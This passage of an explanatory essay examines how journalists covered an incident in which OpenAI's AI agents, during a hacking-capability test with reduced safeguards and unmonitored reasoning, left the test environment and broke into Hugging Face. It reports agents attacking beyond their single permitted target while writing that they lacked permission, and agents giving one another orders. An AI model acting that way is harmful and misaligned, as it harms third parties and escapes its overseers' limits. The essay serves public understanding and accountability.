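Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would keep state laws where they protect people better, but Broadband Breakfast had found no bill text matching it by the end of the month.

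What companies tell a government may also not reach the public. The kill switch draft exempts companies' nonpublic reports from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe an unfixed flaw, but people would still depend on companies and reporters to learn what had happened.

### Who pays for a false alarm and for false reassurance

Both kinds of error can do harm, often to someone other than the person who made the error. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop, which saved the company some time but later harmed Hugging Face.

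Suppose, for example, that stopping a test costs a company $1 million, and that a break-in would cause $50 million in damage, of which the company would pay $5 million. If the company counts everyone's losses, it should stop the test when the chance of a break-in is above 2% (1 ÷ 50). If it counts only its own, the threshold rises to 20% (1 ÷ 5), so it would continue the test at a risk of 10%. Klonick's liability proposal would narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the damage.

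Journalists face few consequences for either error, but a false alarm can frighten readers, make them trust a later warning less and damage a bystander's reputation. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face had to amend its account of the attack to make clear that Modal's own platform was never compromised.

False reassurance can leave the next victim unprepared. A heading in the same article said the AI "didn't know it was hacking", but transcripts in the August report showed agents writing that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. The claim had some support at the time. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face had noticed in the company's logs that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. That was worth reporting, but it didn't show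 that the AI was unaware it was hacking.

An engineer with a stop button has to choose between the two errors, but journalists can report a worrying claim and also state how well supported it is. The Reuters story did this by listing what Reuters could not establish.

### Where reporters get their facts

On 21 July, almost everything the public knew about the models' behaviour inside OpenAI came from OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares. Hugging Face was an independent source only for what happened on its own servers. A week later, OpenAI added seven bullet points and Hugging Face published 23 pages, which gave reporters a second detailed account, though from a company that benefits when people use open models.

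Anonymous sources also have interests, which readers can't assess. Reuters' sources may have wanted to expose carelessness, settle an internal argument or protect themselves. The later record confirmed much of what they said, which is a better reason to trust the story than any guess about their motives.

Some commentators have personal ties to AI companies. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Fortune told readers that Toner had served on OpenAI's board, but not that she was one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Readers might want to know that, although they can check her main claim, about what the law required, without trusting her.

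Publishers also have ties to OpenAI. The Associated Press signed a licensing deal with the company in 2023, and TIME signed one in 2024. The New York Times sued it in 2023. These interests don't predict the coverage very well. For example, TIME's headline blamed OpenAI more directly than most headlines did, despite the deal.

### What a sound incident report contains

A reader needs five things to judge an incident. Reporters could have supplied a version of each within a day of OpenAI's admission, as long as they attributed the company's claims to it.

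| What readers need | What reporters could write by 22 July | What the August reports added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the task | OpenAI, to measure how well its models could hack | Some tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI let some agents work on them for unusually long |
| Which safeguards were off | OpenAI said it had deliberately reduced them | OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' written reasoning |
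| What the system did without instruction | According to OpenAI, its models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find solutions | The instructions limited agents to one target, and agents gave one another orders |
| What outsiders have confirmed | Hugging Face had confirmed the intrusion, but not the models' purpose | METR checked the instructions and many transcripts, but not OpenAI's account of the missed warnings |
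| What is unknown | The dates, the number of agents, any other victims and when OpenAI noticed | The exact prompt, and why many agents suddenly stopped on 12 July |

The first two items are the easiest to leave out because they describe dull decisions that people made before anything dramatic happened, but they are also the ones that show a regulator or another AI company what to change. A claim of autonomy belongs in the third item and needs a source, because outsiders usually haven't seen the AI's instructions and can't tell whether it acted "without instruction."

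Reporters can use the last item as a list of questions to follow up on. Forlini, for example, listed in late July what OpenAI had yet to explain, and reported in August that the prompt was still missing.
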